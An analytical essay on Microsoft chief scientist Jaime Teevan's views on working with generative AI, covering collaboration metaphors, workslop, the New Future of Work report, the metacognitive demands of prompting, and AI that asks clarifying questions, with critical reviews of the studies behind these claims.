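# Jaime Teevan on working with generative AI: collaboration, overreliance and critical thinking

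## Jaime Teevan's work at Microsoft and where her views are recorded

Jaime Teevan is an American computer scientist and the chief scientist of Microsoft. Since late 2022 she has helped build generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content on request, into Word, Excel, Outlook and other Microsoft office software. She argues that people should treat generative AI as a collaborator, stay responsible for what it produces, and keep practising the thinking it could do for them. She also helps summarize the evidence in the debate about AI at work, as a co-editor of the New Future of Work report, a review of research on work that Microsoft has published every year since 2021.

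### From search engines to Office

Teevan began in search. According to *Jaime Teevan (TD ’98)*, a profile in the student science magazine Yale Scientific, she came to Yale planning to study physics, switched after her first programming course, and spent a summer as an intern at Infoseek, an early search engine. People then mostly found things on the web through directory pages that editors compiled by hand. Her senior thesis, which Infoseek bought, used a program to compile them instead. If many pages linked to a page using the same term, that page probably belonged in the directory under that term.

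Teevan began her doctoral work at MIT with a suspicion that people use search engines as much to return to things as to discover them. Over a third of queries turned out to be repeats, and over a third of the links people clicked were ones they had clicked before. She then joined Microsoft Research, where she turned this work into Bing's first personalized search algorithm. She later became interested in "slow search", or what a search engine could do if it did not have to answer instantly, and in microproductivity, which means breaking a large task into pieces small enough to finish in the few minutes before a meeting. According to Microsoft's profile of her, she also led the productivity team at Microsoft Research.

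In 2017 she became technical adviser to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. A year later she became chief scientist, at first for "experiences and devices", the part of the company that included Windows, Office, Teams and the Surface computers.

Teevan told Molly Wood, the host of Microsoft's WorkLab podcast, that her job is to "drive research-backed innovation in our core products", and that Nadella gave it to her because he expected a big disruption in how computers help people get things done. She said research is now part of all of product development: building and tuning models, working out how the software around a model should direct it, and studying the effects on people and organizations. She also connected her earlier work to Copilot, Microsoft's brand for the AI assistants built into its products. People work amid constant interruption, she said, and her research on using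 AI to help them shift their attention between tasks is "at the core of Copilot". That description is generous to her research, given how much Copilot owes to OpenAI's models, but it shows that she thinks Copilot is meant to help people manage their attention.

In a keynote at an MIT conference in 2024, Teevan described how she came to believe in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which are trained to predict text and can converse in ordinary language. MIT Sloan wrote up the talk in *Want to make the most of generative AI?* About a year and a half earlier, she had met Nadella and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to discuss GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. She went in as a sceptic who knew the right questions to ask and how to break the model. She was impressed that, over repeated exchanges, it kept track of the context, coped with ambiguity, and handled conflicting constraints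 with nuance. On the short drive home she pulled over. "I sat there, and I screamed," she told the audience; she had not expected to see such a system in her lifetime.

Teevan told this story of how she changed her mind on stage, as an executive of the company selling the resulting product, so it is very weak evidence of what office workers gain from AI. The detail is more useful, because she picked out three abilities that spreadsheets and word processors had never had, and most of what she has argued since starts from them.

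In the sprint that followed, Teevan said at MIT, Microsoft needed not only the model but also the computing power to run it continuously, a secure way to feed it sensitive data, and a place for it in people's existing routines. Hazenbush (2023), in *Time100 AI List Features CRA Board Member Jaime Teevan*, reported that she had by then spent a year leading the integration of GPT-4 into Word, Excel and Outlook. She told Wood that in the early weeks, two teams disagreed about what the first Copilot should look like, and each wrote a document setting out its vision. The group gave both documents to a language model and asked it what was similar, what was different and which questions remained. The disagreement had felt large, but the comparison showed only two real points of contention, which the teams then settled. We can't know whether a good chairperson would have got there as fast, but the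 process resembles the one she later advocated, in which people write down what they think and use the model to compare their views before deciding for themselves.

### From commands to conversation

These views rest on the claim that software has taken over the work of translating what a user wants into commands. Someone who wanted to think about next quarter's budget used to open Excel, decide what kind of table would answer the question, and turn that into what Teevan calls "a bunch of button clicks". Now the person can ask what the budget looks like.

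The other half of the claim concerns what comes back. In *Ideas*, a Microsoft Research podcast, Teevan, Butler and colleagues discussed the metaphors people use for AI, and Teevan observed that all earlier dealings with computers were deterministic: a person told the machine exactly what to do, and the same instruction gave the same result. Language models are stochastic, meaning that chance enters into their output. For the text so far, a model computes how likely each possible next fragment of a word is. The software around it then usually draws one of the likelier fragments, partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Ask the same question twice and the second answer may differ. (Teevan compared the training to "a giant game of Mad Libs" in which the model guesses a hidden word. That is close enough for a podcast, though models of the GPT family learn by guessing what comes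 next.)

Historically, the contrast is somewhat less clear-cut. Teevan told Wood that search was probably the first AI application people used at scale, and the place where they first practised expressing an intent to a computer. Her own personalized search already gave two people different results for the same words. Her point about chance also combines randomness with error, although a deterministic program can be wrong every time and a stochastic one can be reliably right. Her example in the podcast was counting the r's in "strawberry", which early chatbots famously failed to do, but that failure had more to do with how models split words into fragments than with randomness. Users need to check answers because an answer can read smoothly and still be wrong, and because a loosely worded request leaves room for misunderstanding. Variation makes this worse, because one good answer is weaker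 evidence that the next will be good.

A prompt is the instruction and context that a person gives a model. The context can be far larger than the instruction. When someone types a six-word request, Copilot may add the whole conversation so far, the open document, emails and meeting transcripts. Teevan thinks this context matters at least as much as the model does.

Teevan uses "grounding" to mean both the back-and-forth by which people reach a shared understanding and the engineering practice of giving a model background material for its answer. Background material doesn't guarantee shared understanding, since a model with a thousand company documents in its prompt may still misinterpret what the user wants.

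Metacognition means monitoring and directing one's own thinking, for example by noticing that a question is vague or deciding how to approach a task before starting it. Teevan has called the model a partner in this process, for brainstorming and working out ideas.

Overreliance means accepting wrong or unsuitable AI output because the user did not check it well enough. It depends on the person as well as the tool, so it can grow even as the tool improves if people reduce their checking faster than the errors decline.

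Augmentation is the use of AI to extend what people can do rather than automate what they already do. Teevan's favourite example is the map. People first printed out online maps, which was only slightly faster than what they had done before. Location data from phones later made it possible to predict traffic and then to run ride-hailing services, which were new uses. She expects AI to follow the same course. Although she argues for augmentation, she also mentions twice, in passing, that her children can no longer read a map, which is a fair warning about its risks.

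### How the New Future of Work report is made

The report began in 2020, when researchers from across Microsoft started pooling what they knew about the sudden move to remote work during the pandemic. They published the first edition in 2021. Later editions covered hybrid work and then, from 2023, generative AI.

Jenna Butler, a Microsoft researcher who has worked on the report from the beginning, described its method in *Ideas*. The contributors gather the past year's research from inside and outside the company and condense it into short statements, each of which they can back with studies. They write only about areas where they have a researcher of their own and feel confident enough in the data to make what Butler called "a pretty bold claim". This rule keeps them from writing about research they don't know well, but it also means that the report's coverage depends on which researchers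 Microsoft employs, and that questions with unclear evidence are less likely to be included than those with clear answers. Readers can check each statement against the studies behind it, but it is much harder for them to tell what was left out.

*New Future of Work Report 2025* (Butler, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition, dated December 2025. Microsoft's publication page names 54 authors, and the report's citation line lists eleven editors, with Teevan last. Jake Hofman, who edited a section, credits Butler and Rebecca Janssen with driving the work. Teevan leads the wider research initiative behind the report, has written introductions to it, and presents it to the public. She was amused when she reread the old introductions. In 2021 she had written that work would never be the same, in 2022 that it was changing faster than it had in a generation, and in 2023 that people were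 living through two generational shifts at once. She now thinks these were all part of one long change in how digital technology helps people get things done.

No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but one may be close, since Butler gives December as the usual month. Microsoft's *New Future of Work* (2026), a post of 9 April 2026, summarizes the December 2025 report, although it refers to "this year's" report and includes a picture captioned "New Future of Work 2026".

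The report includes unfavorable findings about AI. The April post, for instance, cites a survey in which 40% of US employees said they had received "workslop" in the past month (AI-made work that looks polished but lacks accuracy or substance, so others have to fix it). It also cites evidence that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed jobs.

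### Which words are hers

Teevan has talked about AI in many places since 2023, and some of them record her views much more closely than others.

The first sources for Teevan's views are the articles she signs alone. These include her LinkedIn articles, several of which are about prompting, and *From One to Many*, an essay on Microsoft's own site about moving AI from individual to shared work. In one LinkedIn article, "Creating a Science-Forward Organization", she argues that it no longer makes sense for a company to start from a known need and build deterministic features to meet it. Corporate communications staff may have contributed to any of these articles, but she put her name to the arguments.

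Recorded talks and full interviews are nearly as good, and better for seeing how she handles a question. Microsoft's list of her appearances includes a talk at TEDxPenn, a conversation with Scott Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University, and an episode of the podcast *Possible* that she recorded with Reid Hoffman in March 2023, on the day Microsoft launched Copilot for Office. The WorkLab interview, which Microsoft released on 19 November 2024, is available as a long transcript. It includes a notice that guests' opinions are their own and may not reflect Microsoft's position, even though Teevan is the company's chief scientist.

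*Ideas*, from 2026, needs more careful attribution because Teevan is the host and most of the findings in it come from her three guests. For example, Butler reports a finding from her work with her co-workers that developers who saw AI as a collaborator got more out of it. Teevan agrees, then wonders whether such a human metaphor limits people's imagination.

Journalists' accounts also quote Teevan, but the journalists chose which of her words to include. MIT Sloan's article is one such account. Charter, a publication about the workplace, printed excerpts from an onstage interview, which it says it edited for length and clarity. UNLEASH's *Jaime Teevan* reports a keynote and an interview from a human-resources conference in Las Vegas in 2026. Commentary is a less direct source for her views. Serious Insights' *AI Collaboration Is the Work* quotes her closing keynote to a conference of Microsoft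 365 users, where she said that technology and organizational structures are "co-evolving". It then calls for "a more forceful interpretation" about authority and how people exercise it, which is the commentator's interpretation rather than Teevan's.

Conference programmes show only what she planned to talk about. SharePoint Europe's *From One to Many* announced a keynote on collaborative AI. HumanX's *Jaime Teevan* announced a session in April 2026, and MIT Technology Review's *The Adaptive Workplace* (2026) announced a session for 1 October about how AI may reshape the way organizations think together.

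The jointly signed texts are the least personal. Ten people signed the April 2026 post, with Teevan listed first, and the report behind it has 54 authors. She presumably stands behind both in general, but quoting any one sentence from them as her opinion would be a mistake.

### Her commercial position

Teevan helps to build and promote the products she discusses. MIT Technology Review's conference biography credits her with leading the creation of M365 Copilot, the version of Copilot for Microsoft's office software, and Wood introduced her on WorkLab as the person colleagues look to for "why it matters". According to Shutterstock's *Jaime Teevan*, she also joined the stock image company's board in July 2024.

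This should affect how much weight a reader gives to different kinds of statement, though it doesn't make her wrong. When she told the MIT audience that people using generative AI feel more efficient and enjoy work more, she was relaying Microsoft's research on a technology Microsoft sells. People's sense of their own efficiency is also weak evidence of it. Such claims need checking against the study behind them, and preferably against a second study by other researchers.

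Her warnings deserve more weight because they go against her employer's commercial interests. In 2024 she cited help with email replies and blank pages as a benefit of AI, while complaining that people were not being imaginative enough. By 2026, at the Las Vegas conference, she was saying that using AI only for individual productivity was "literally the most boring way possible" to use it, and mocking a future in which some people generate documents with AI so that others can summarize them with AI. Microsoft sells tools for both tasks. But it also sells the remedy she proposes, AI for whole teams, so even her criticism of its current product is partly a case for buying a newer one.

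## AI as a collaborator for individuals and teams

Teevan calls AI a collaborator because the word "tool" brings habits people learned from older software. In a discussion of metaphors with colleagues on the *Ideas* podcast, she said that thinking of AI as a collaborator helps people "break out of the deterministic context". The difference matters most when a result is bad, because people tend to conclude that a tool can't do the job, whereas they would explain the task to a colleague again, fill in what the colleague didn't know, and look at the next version.

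Teevan doubted the word "collaborator" almost at once. She said that a "slightly anthropomorphic metaphor" may limit people's imagination, because AI can do things that no colleague can, such as work very fast and pull together what hundreds or thousands of people have written in ordinary language. She was looking for a better metaphor but didn't have one yet.

Butler then brought up "AI isn't human", an article Teevan had posted on LinkedIn. He said that thinking about how AI differs from people can free companies from automating whatever a person already does. "We can just hire more people, too," Teevan added. This is a stronger objection to the colleague metaphor than the one about imagination, because if AI is only a fast colleague, a company could get much the same by hiring more people.

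Her guests were not committed to the word either. Hofman compared working with AI to supervising interns and students who know a lot but don't always get things right. Janssen said she usually tries to see AI as a tool, but goes back and forth with it instead of accepting its first output. This back-and-forth may be the useful part of the metaphor, and people can do it whatever they believe about the software.

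### Two Microsoft studies of the framing

For *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (2025), Butler and her co-workers interviewed 54 developers in 27 pairs. Each pair worked on the same team and matched in role, seniority and main programming language, but one used AI often and the other rarely. Frequent users tended to see the AI as a collaborator, rather like a junior colleague whose work needs checking. Infrequent users saw it as a feature of their software. Butler said that when the AI failed, people who saw it as a collaborator suspected their own prompt and tried again, while people who saw it as a tool looked for the few jobs it suited.

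Pairing people within teams rules out the explanation that some teams have better managers or easier code, but it can't show that the attitude led people to use AI more. A developer whose first attempts went well has reason to keep using the AI and to speak warmly of it afterwards. Interviews also don't measure whether the frequent users wrote better code. Butler mentioned another finding from *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* that should make managers wary of output figures. Some developers felt pressure to produce more with AI but didn't know how, so they worked harder in their old ways and looked more productive once they had AI.

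A randomized trial gives better evidence of cause, and Janssen described one on the podcast. She said that people whose training presented AI as a collaborator had a better experience and different outcomes. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026), which Janssen co-authored, appears to report the same trial. It took place at a training day for 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom had Copilot. Half got standard training on Copilot's features and how to word prompts. The other half learned to treat it as a "thought partner" or a smart intern, and practised refining its answers over several exchanges. Each person then wrote a response to three concerns about AI at Gap: privacy, job losses and energy use.

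A language model graded the documents out of 20. The thought-partner group averaged 18.1 and the other group 17.3. If the training had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 22% of the time, so the main result is not statistically significant. The test was also too easy, since 68% of the documents got full marks. The researchers therefore compared the share of perfect scores, which was 77% in the thought-partner group and 62% in the other. That difference is statistically significant, but they chose the measure after seeing the scores. Only 87 of the 194 people in the thought-partner group handed in a document, compared with 123 of 194 in the other. The thought-partner group also worked in the afternoon, while the other group worked in the morning.

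The training did not significantly raise people's agreement that AI is a thought partner, which is an even bigger problem for the theory. If the training barely changed how people saw AI, we can't learn much from a difference in their documents about the effect of seeing it that way. The April 2026 summary of the New Future of Work report goes much further than either study, neither of which compared organizations. In it, Microsoft says that the organizations with the biggest gains are the ones treating AI as a collaborative partner.

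### Whether people and AI do better together

"Collaborator" also suggests that a person and an AI will do better together than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the combination. They measured differences in performance using Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, the combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone, a fairly large gain, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the people or the AI did better alone.

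Two experiments in their sample show how this happens. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people advised by the AI 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. Across the whole sample, people and AI together did better than either alone when the person was the stronger of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

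Most of these experiments asked people to choose among fixed options, often with the help of older kinds of AI. Results were better on tasks that involved creating something, which are closer to what Copilot does, though the average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Generative AI hasn't changed the overall result so far, although the creation tasks gave reason to hope it would. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and pool 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. Combinations beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, combinations fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The agents may have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at each stage, but the pattern matches the earlier one, which came from an almost entirely different set of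 studies.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the studies behind the 2024 analysis did too little to help people learn, so participants couldn't adapt how they worked with the AI. That seems plausible, since someone using a system for the first time in a laboratory is not much like someone who has used it daily for a year. But nobody has yet shown that practice closes the gap.

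The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it fits some of the ways people collaborate, with each person doing the part they are good at. Overall, the evidence supports the modest version of Teevan's claim, that AI helps people do better than they would alone. That improvement still matters a lot where law, safety or ethics requires a person to stay involved.

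### Shah's case against the word

Chirag Shah, who studies information systems at the University of Washington, argues in *Oil and Water* (2025) that people and AI are incompatible as collaborators and that no improvement in the interface will change this. People look for information because they are uncertain, and finding it changes what they understand, whereas a model processes text without being uncertain about anything. People also come to understand a subject slowly, while a model returns a finished answer at once and keeps its context only through engineering. Finally, only people have a stake in the answer. Shah wants designers to treat AI as infrastructure and to show clearly which parts of a result come from human judgment.

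Shah's point about stakes is the strongest, and Teevan accepts its practical consequence when she says that people remain accountable. The point about time is weaker now that agents work on one problem for hours. But Shah is mostly asking what collaboration is, while Teevan is asking which attitude helps people get good work out of AI. Thinking of AI as a collaborator could teach good habits even if the description is false. To refute Teevan, Shah would need evidence that the word "collaborator" leads to bad designs or misplaced trust, which the essay asserts but doesn't show. The danger is plausible. *The Mirror and the Black Box* (2026) argues that the metaphors people choose for AI affect whether they trust it too much or use it too little.

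The computer scientist Mina Lee and her collaborators take an opposing view, described in the University of Chicago's *Rethinking AI as a Thought Partner*. They want designers to build AI that complements human reasoning and adapts to the user. This approach treats the differences Shah lists as design problems. In *AI can't really be your 'companion'*, Dhariwal and Dhariwal are closer to Teevan's own doubt. They accept that AI is useful but want new words for working with it, because words like "coworker" belong to relationships between people.

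### Augmentation, jobs and agents

The kind of AI people build matters more than what they call it. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* divides tools into two groups. Automation tools, such as dishwashers and automatic transmissions, do a job without oversight and replace human skill at it. Collaboration tools work alongside a skilled person.

Teevan and her co-editors favour augmentation over automation. Butler said she had put the same diagram by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson into the report three years running. It shows far more room for extending what people can do than for automating what they do now. Janssen complained that people keep asking whether AI can do what they already do and seldom ask what it could help them do for the first time. These claims are about what is possible, and companies may still choose automation. It is easy to make a business case for automating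 a task because the company already knows what the task costs.

According to Microsoft, large studies find no clear overall effect on unemployment, hours worked or job openings. The main exception is the 16% fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs more exposed to AI, relative to less exposed jobs. For example, if employment in the less exposed jobs had grown from 100 to 105, employment in the exposed jobs would have fallen from 100 to about 88. Janssen cautioned on the podcast that separating AI's effect from wider economic trends will take more time and evidence. If AI is the cause, the damage could outlast the lost jobs, because people learn the skills for senior work by doing junior work.

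Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, forecast in 2026 that AI would soon automate much of office work. Butler told Teevan that she didn't want a future in which agents replace people's work. Both positions could hold if AI takes over today's tasks and people move on to new ones, as Teevan's map example from the previous section suggests. The figure for young workers is an early sign that some people may have trouble making that move.

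AI agents now often finish software tasks on their own that would take a skilled person a day, and the word "collaborator" fits this work less well. Janssen wondered on the podcast whether collaborating means working with someone or working for someone. On these tasks, the person writes the brief and judges the result, with little conversation in between. People seem to slide easily into this kind of delegation. UNU's *When Your Teammate Is a Bot* describes an MIT experiment in which 2,310 people made advertisements with either a human or an AI partner. Those with an AI partner delegated 17% more work and made 62% fewer direct edits to the text. Their text was better, but their advertisements were more alike.

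When an agent does a task better than its user, the meta-analyses suggest that the user should interfere less. But they measured performance on tasks that researchers had already chosen. At work, someone still has to decide whether the task is worth doing and notice when the brief is wrong. Teevan's advice therefore applies best at the start and end of a long job, and little in the middle.

### When one person's gain costs the group

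Since 2025 Teevan has talked less about how individuals should work with AI and more about how their use affects others. In her 2026 keynote in Las Vegas, which UNLEASH reported, she said the biggest mistake an organization can make is to pursue individual productivity "without thinking about collective efficiency". She said that what people do alone has "externalities", meaning effects that fall on others.

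Her main example is workslop, which begins when someone asks AI for a report, gets a polished one in minutes and passes it on without working through it. The reader can't easily tell that anything is missing, because good prose used to take effort and so was a rough sign of care. Teevan said good and bad content are hard to tell apart "when it's all so beautiful and well worded". The reader then has to work out what the report means, correct it or start again. She told Charter that this amounts to "transferring the work from the creator to the receiver", which is close to the wording Gizmodo quoted from the researchers who coined the term.

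Suppose a manager saves 40 minutes by using AI to write a project update, but eight colleagues each spend ten extra minutes working out what it commits them to. The group loses 80 minutes to save 40. If the manager instead spends 15 of the saved minutes shortening the draft, and each colleague loses only two minutes, the manager saves 25 minutes, the colleagues lose 16 in total, and the group saves nine. A company that measured only the manager's time would prefer the first version.

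Teevan told Charter that people with Copilot create 10% more documents and read 11% fewer emails, and added that individual changes are the easiest to measure. Microsoft's document count doesn't show whether the increase means more useful work or more reading for other people.

She also described doing this herself. She sometimes asks Copilot to combine everything she has written about the future of work, has no time to review the result, and saves it anyway. Copilot can then use that file in later answers, so an unchecked draft "becomes truth in my corpus". Any errors in it will affect Teevan herself a few months later, and in a shared folder they could affect anyone. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside* reports the same concern about whole companies, where such errors compound and make shared knowledge worse.

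Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "workslop" in *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*. The coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab had surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online in August and September 2025. Microsoft's figure of 40% of employees receiving workslop comes from this survey, and respondents said each case took almost two hours to deal with. UNLEASH repeated the survey's best-known figure, $9 million a year in lost productivity, without saying that BetterUp gives it for an organization of 10,000 workers.

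BetterUp also puts the cost at $186 a month per employee, which would come to $22 million a year for 10,000 people. This matches its other estimate only if the $186 applies just to the 41% who receive workslop. For those 4,100 people, the cost would be about $9.15 million a year, or about $76 a month for each of the 10,000 employees.

The survey is decent evidence that workslop is common, but weak evidence of what it costs, because the figure rests on people's own estimates of their pay and lost time and leaves out whatever the senders saved. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) rightly points out that offices produced bad memos and slides long before AI. BetterUp also sells coaching as a remedy.

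In *Why People Create AI "Workslop"*, Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026) report that 53% of respondents admitted sending colleagues AI-made work that was unhelpful or low in effort or quality, at least some of the time. The main reason they gave was that they were stretched too thin. 41% said their leaders had encouraged them to use AI without giving them detailed instructions. People who felt competent and in control with AI were half as likely to produce workslop. These are correlations, but they support Teevan's view that better prompting by individuals won't fix the problem.

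### AI for shared goals

Teevan proposed a remedy in *From One to Many*, published in February 2026. She argues that a team should agree on its goal and on what the model needs to know before anyone writes a prompt, and should judge the output together. She also expects conversations to replace documents as the main product of office work. Software would then have to record how a group's intentions changed and where each piece of knowledge came from. Teevan also wants developers to train models to work with groups by taking turns, handling conflicting requests and following the group's norms.

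She told Charter that current models are poor at this because developers train them to give the best response to one person's instruction. The training data contains little group conversation, and some of it comes from sources like congressional transcripts, which don't sound much like work meetings. Still, she called the larger problem a human one and a matter of leadership. Her first proposal doesn't require a new model, since any team could already write down its goal and background material.

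The evidence on teams is mixed at best. Microsoft says that people using AI as a team often do worse than one person using AI. Farach and colleagues cite a field experiment at Procter & Gamble in which teams with AI performed best. But they also cite research finding that adding AI to a team often reduces coordination, communication and trust.

Their own trial at Gap tested a practice very close to the one Teevan recommends. She had told Charter, with approval, that some people now meet to talk a document through and use the conversation to produce it, instead of dividing up the sections. Before the individual task, half of the 194 pairs had to meet on Teams, discuss a plan for adopting AI, and have Copilot draft it from the transcript. The other pairs used Copilot however they liked. The pairs who had to meet averaged 10.7 points out of 22, compared with 15.6 for the others. Only 71 of the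 97 pairs who had to meet produced a document, compared with 93 of the other 97.

Some of that gap arose because the grading model gave longer documents higher scores. Adjusting for length reduces the difference from 5.0 points to 3.3. These pairs also worked in the afternoon, but tiredness would need to have about three times its largest known effect to explain the result. Many pairs never connected, but even the pairs that followed the routine as intended scored well below those left to themselves.

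Farach and colleagues expect this kind of joint work to help when partners know different things, but their trial mostly paired people from the same part of the business, who had less to learn from each other. A fairer test of Teevan's proposal would pair people from different departments and give them more than 30 minutes.

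## The thinking that prompting demands, and AI that asks questions

Many people first tried generative AI because they were stuck in front of a blank page. A year into building language models into Office, Teevan (2024) wrote in the Fortune article *Microsoft's chief scientist* that the prompt box had become a new blank page. People often don't know what to ask for, because the models can do so many things. They also have to word a request differently for a model than they would for a colleague, and wording that works today may not work on the next model.

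Teevan had already given advice on wording prompts in *To Work Well with GenAI, You Need to Learn How to Talk to It*, an article for Harvard Business Review. Her main point was that a model needs more background than a person. When she emails a researcher on her team, both of them remember their past brainstorming sessions, but a model drafting the email has no information about those sessions unless she describes them. She asks for at least three versions of a title or paragraph and splits large requests into steps. With a long article, for example, she first asks for an outline, then for the questions an executive should ask about it. If a prompt fails, she rewords it, although even researchers can't always explain why one wording works and another doesn't.

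The same article relies on an old principle of software design, that people find it easier to recognize a command than to recall it. Microsoft therefore supplies libraries of ready-made prompts, and Teevan keeps a file of her own favourites. She expected prompt support to become like the "ribbon", the strip of commands across the top of Word and Excel. This expectation is odd given her view that natural language has freed people from clicking buttons, and it suggests that saying what one wants is harder than it sounds.

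### Four demands on the user

Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*. Four of the seven authors worked at Microsoft Research, and the other three came from British universities but were working for Microsoft at the time. On Microsoft Research's podcast *Abstracts*, Lev Tankelevitch compared a person using AI to a manager, who has to know the goal, divide up the work, decide what to delegate and judge the results. All of this takes metacognition, and the paper's framework includes four metacognitive abilities: self-awareness, task decomposition, well-adjusted confidence and flexibility.

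Teevan's example in Fortune of turning a document into slides illustrates each of them. Suppose the document is a 30-page report on a trial of new customer-service software, and the slides are for a ten-minute meeting with executives who must decide whether to pay for it.

Self-awareness means knowing one's own goals, abilities and habits. The presenter wants a decision about money, but the prompt "turn this into slides" leaves that out. If she made the slides by hand, she could let the goal guide her choices without stating it, but to prompt a model she has to put it into words. Dang and colleagues, whose work the framework draws on, found that writers had more trouble instructing a model than letting it continue from their own text. To write instructions, they had to stop thinking about their argument.

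Task decomposition, which means breaking a job into steps, matters most when the presenter writes the prompt. She might pick the findings relevant to the decision, put them in order, add the cost, and only then ask for slides.

Confidence matters at every stage. Tankelevitch and colleagues call it well adjusted when it matches a person's real ability and helps them tell good output from bad. Suppose a slide lists a 30% fall in complaints that, according to the report, happened in only one of four regions. The presenter will probably notice the error if she wrote the report, but if a colleague wrote it, she needs to know that she might miss it. Before starting, she also has to judge whether she could make five slides faster by hand and, if the whole deck turns out poor, whether the problem is her prompt or the model.

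People may be bad at this. In a chess experiment that the framework cites, how much players relied on an AI depended on their confidence in themselves, not in the AI. Microsoft's later survey of 319 knowledge workers also linked self-confidence to closer scrutiny of AI output. Other experiments found that people judge an answer more likely to be right if it appears quickly, which is worrying because AI can produce a slide deck in seconds.

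Flexibility means noticing that an approach isn't working and changing it. If the third deck still follows the report chapter by chapter, the presenter should probably write an outline herself instead of rewording the request again. Changing approach can be hard. When Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched non-experts try to improve a chatbot, some avoided effective prompts even after the interviewer had shown them that they worked. Flexibility also matters over weeks of use. Some programmers turned off the automatic suggestions of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, because they found them more disruptive than helpful.

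Tankelevitch and colleagues' argument is theoretical, and they ran no experiment of their own. They combined psychology research, much of it based on memory tests and reasoning puzzles, with other researchers' studies of people using AI. They acknowledge that nobody had yet measured and manipulated self-confidence with generative AI. One study also counts against their argument, because it found no overreliance among beginners learning to program with AI.

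The four abilities are also broad enough to explain almost any failure after the fact. When people in the chatbot study insisted on polite but ineffective prompts, the authors suggested a lack of self-awareness, badly adjusted confidence, inflexibility, or some combination. A more precise theory would predict which of these causes a given failure. Still, the framework is useful for design because it separates deciding what to ask for from deciding how to word it, and Microsoft's prompt libraries mostly help with the wording.

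Teevan has taken up the idea more than the vocabulary. She used the word "metacognitive" on Microsoft's WorkLab podcast, but her two articles make similar points in everyday language. In a March talk with the same title as the paper, Tankelevitch (2024) described an assistant that asks for an outline before drafting a proposal from an earlier document. Teevan's slides example, which appeared three months later, is nearly the same proposal. She doesn't cite him, so this may be a coincidence.

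### AI that prompts people

Teevan's answer to the blank prompt box is to have AI ask the questions. She wrote in Fortune that people shouldn't have to find exactly the right question, because "AI really needs to be prompting us". She described three roles for AI.

When AI acts as a clarifier, it asks for what the person left out. If you asked a colleague to make slides, they would want to know who the audience is and how much detail to include. Teevan thinks AI should ask too, instead of always searching for background on its own. Its questions may differ from a colleague's. For someone who wants title ideas, the most useful question may be whether they have a sample title they like, because models produce better ideas when they have an example.

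AI acts as a provocateur when it challenges what the person already thinks. Teevan asks it how different readers might react to a difficult email. While writing the Fortune article, she asked which counterpoints she had missed, and the model responded with a question about how AI's own limitations might affect the questions it asks. She argues that such questions "don't need to be perfect to get us thinking". That seems right, because a poor question usually only wastes people's time, while a wrong answer can mislead those who trust it.

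But Teevan had to ask for the challenge. Someone who asks what they have missed is already monitoring their own thinking, and the people who most need a challenge are probably the least likely to ask for one.

In *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024), an essay that Teevan has shared, Advait Sarkar wants software to offer criticism without being asked. Sarkar, a Microsoft researcher and co-author of the metacognition framework, begins with a history professor who asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot how to evaluate Thomas Jefferson's legacy and got a smooth paragraph about a "complex and contradictory figure". That answer isn't simply right or wrong. A historian would ask who produced the account, from which sources, and how other accounts differ, and Sarkar wants software to help ordinary readers ask the same questions.

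Sarkar submitted the essay in August 2023. When Teevan wrote in June 2024 that AI should challenge us as well as obey us, she was probably drawing on his work. But Teevan wants AI to ask about the audience and then make the slides, while Sarkar's provocateur "does not generate slides". It looks for weak arguments and hidden assumptions, and may ask whether the work is worth doing. For the presenter, that could mean asking whether the executives need a presentation or just a one-page note with the cost on it.

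AI can act as a conversation catalyst by suggesting questions for people to discuss with each other. This idea came partly from daily calls that Teevan held when Microsoft began building Copilot. Few people there had access to the model, so she shared her screen with staff from Word, Outlook and Teams and tried out prompts with them. Each team learned from what the others asked. She now suggests asking Copilot during a meeting which questions are still unresolved, and she told WorkLab that the important skill in future will be "how do we prompt people?"

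### A model trained to ask

Developers usually train chatbots by rewarding the reply that a judge prefers straight away. A question earns little reward under this system because it hasn't helped yet. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, a project of Stanford, Microsoft and Georgia Tech, rewarded replies for where they led. For each candidate reply, a second model played the user and continued the conversation. The software then scored the whole conversation:

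score = task success − length penalty + engagement

Task success might mean that the finished code passes its tests. The length penalty grows with the amount of text, up to a maximum of 1, and another model rates engagement from 0 to 1. A reply's reward is its average score over the simulated conversations, so a question can score higher than other replies if it leads to a better result later. The researchers tried looking one, two and three exchanges ahead, and found that two gave a good balance between the benefit and the computation required.

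In one simulated task, a user asked for code to split a text file into words. Without asking, the original model wrote code that also converted the text to lower case and removed common words. The user objected, but the final code was still wrong. The model trained to ask questions asked the user about these choices first, and its code passed every test.

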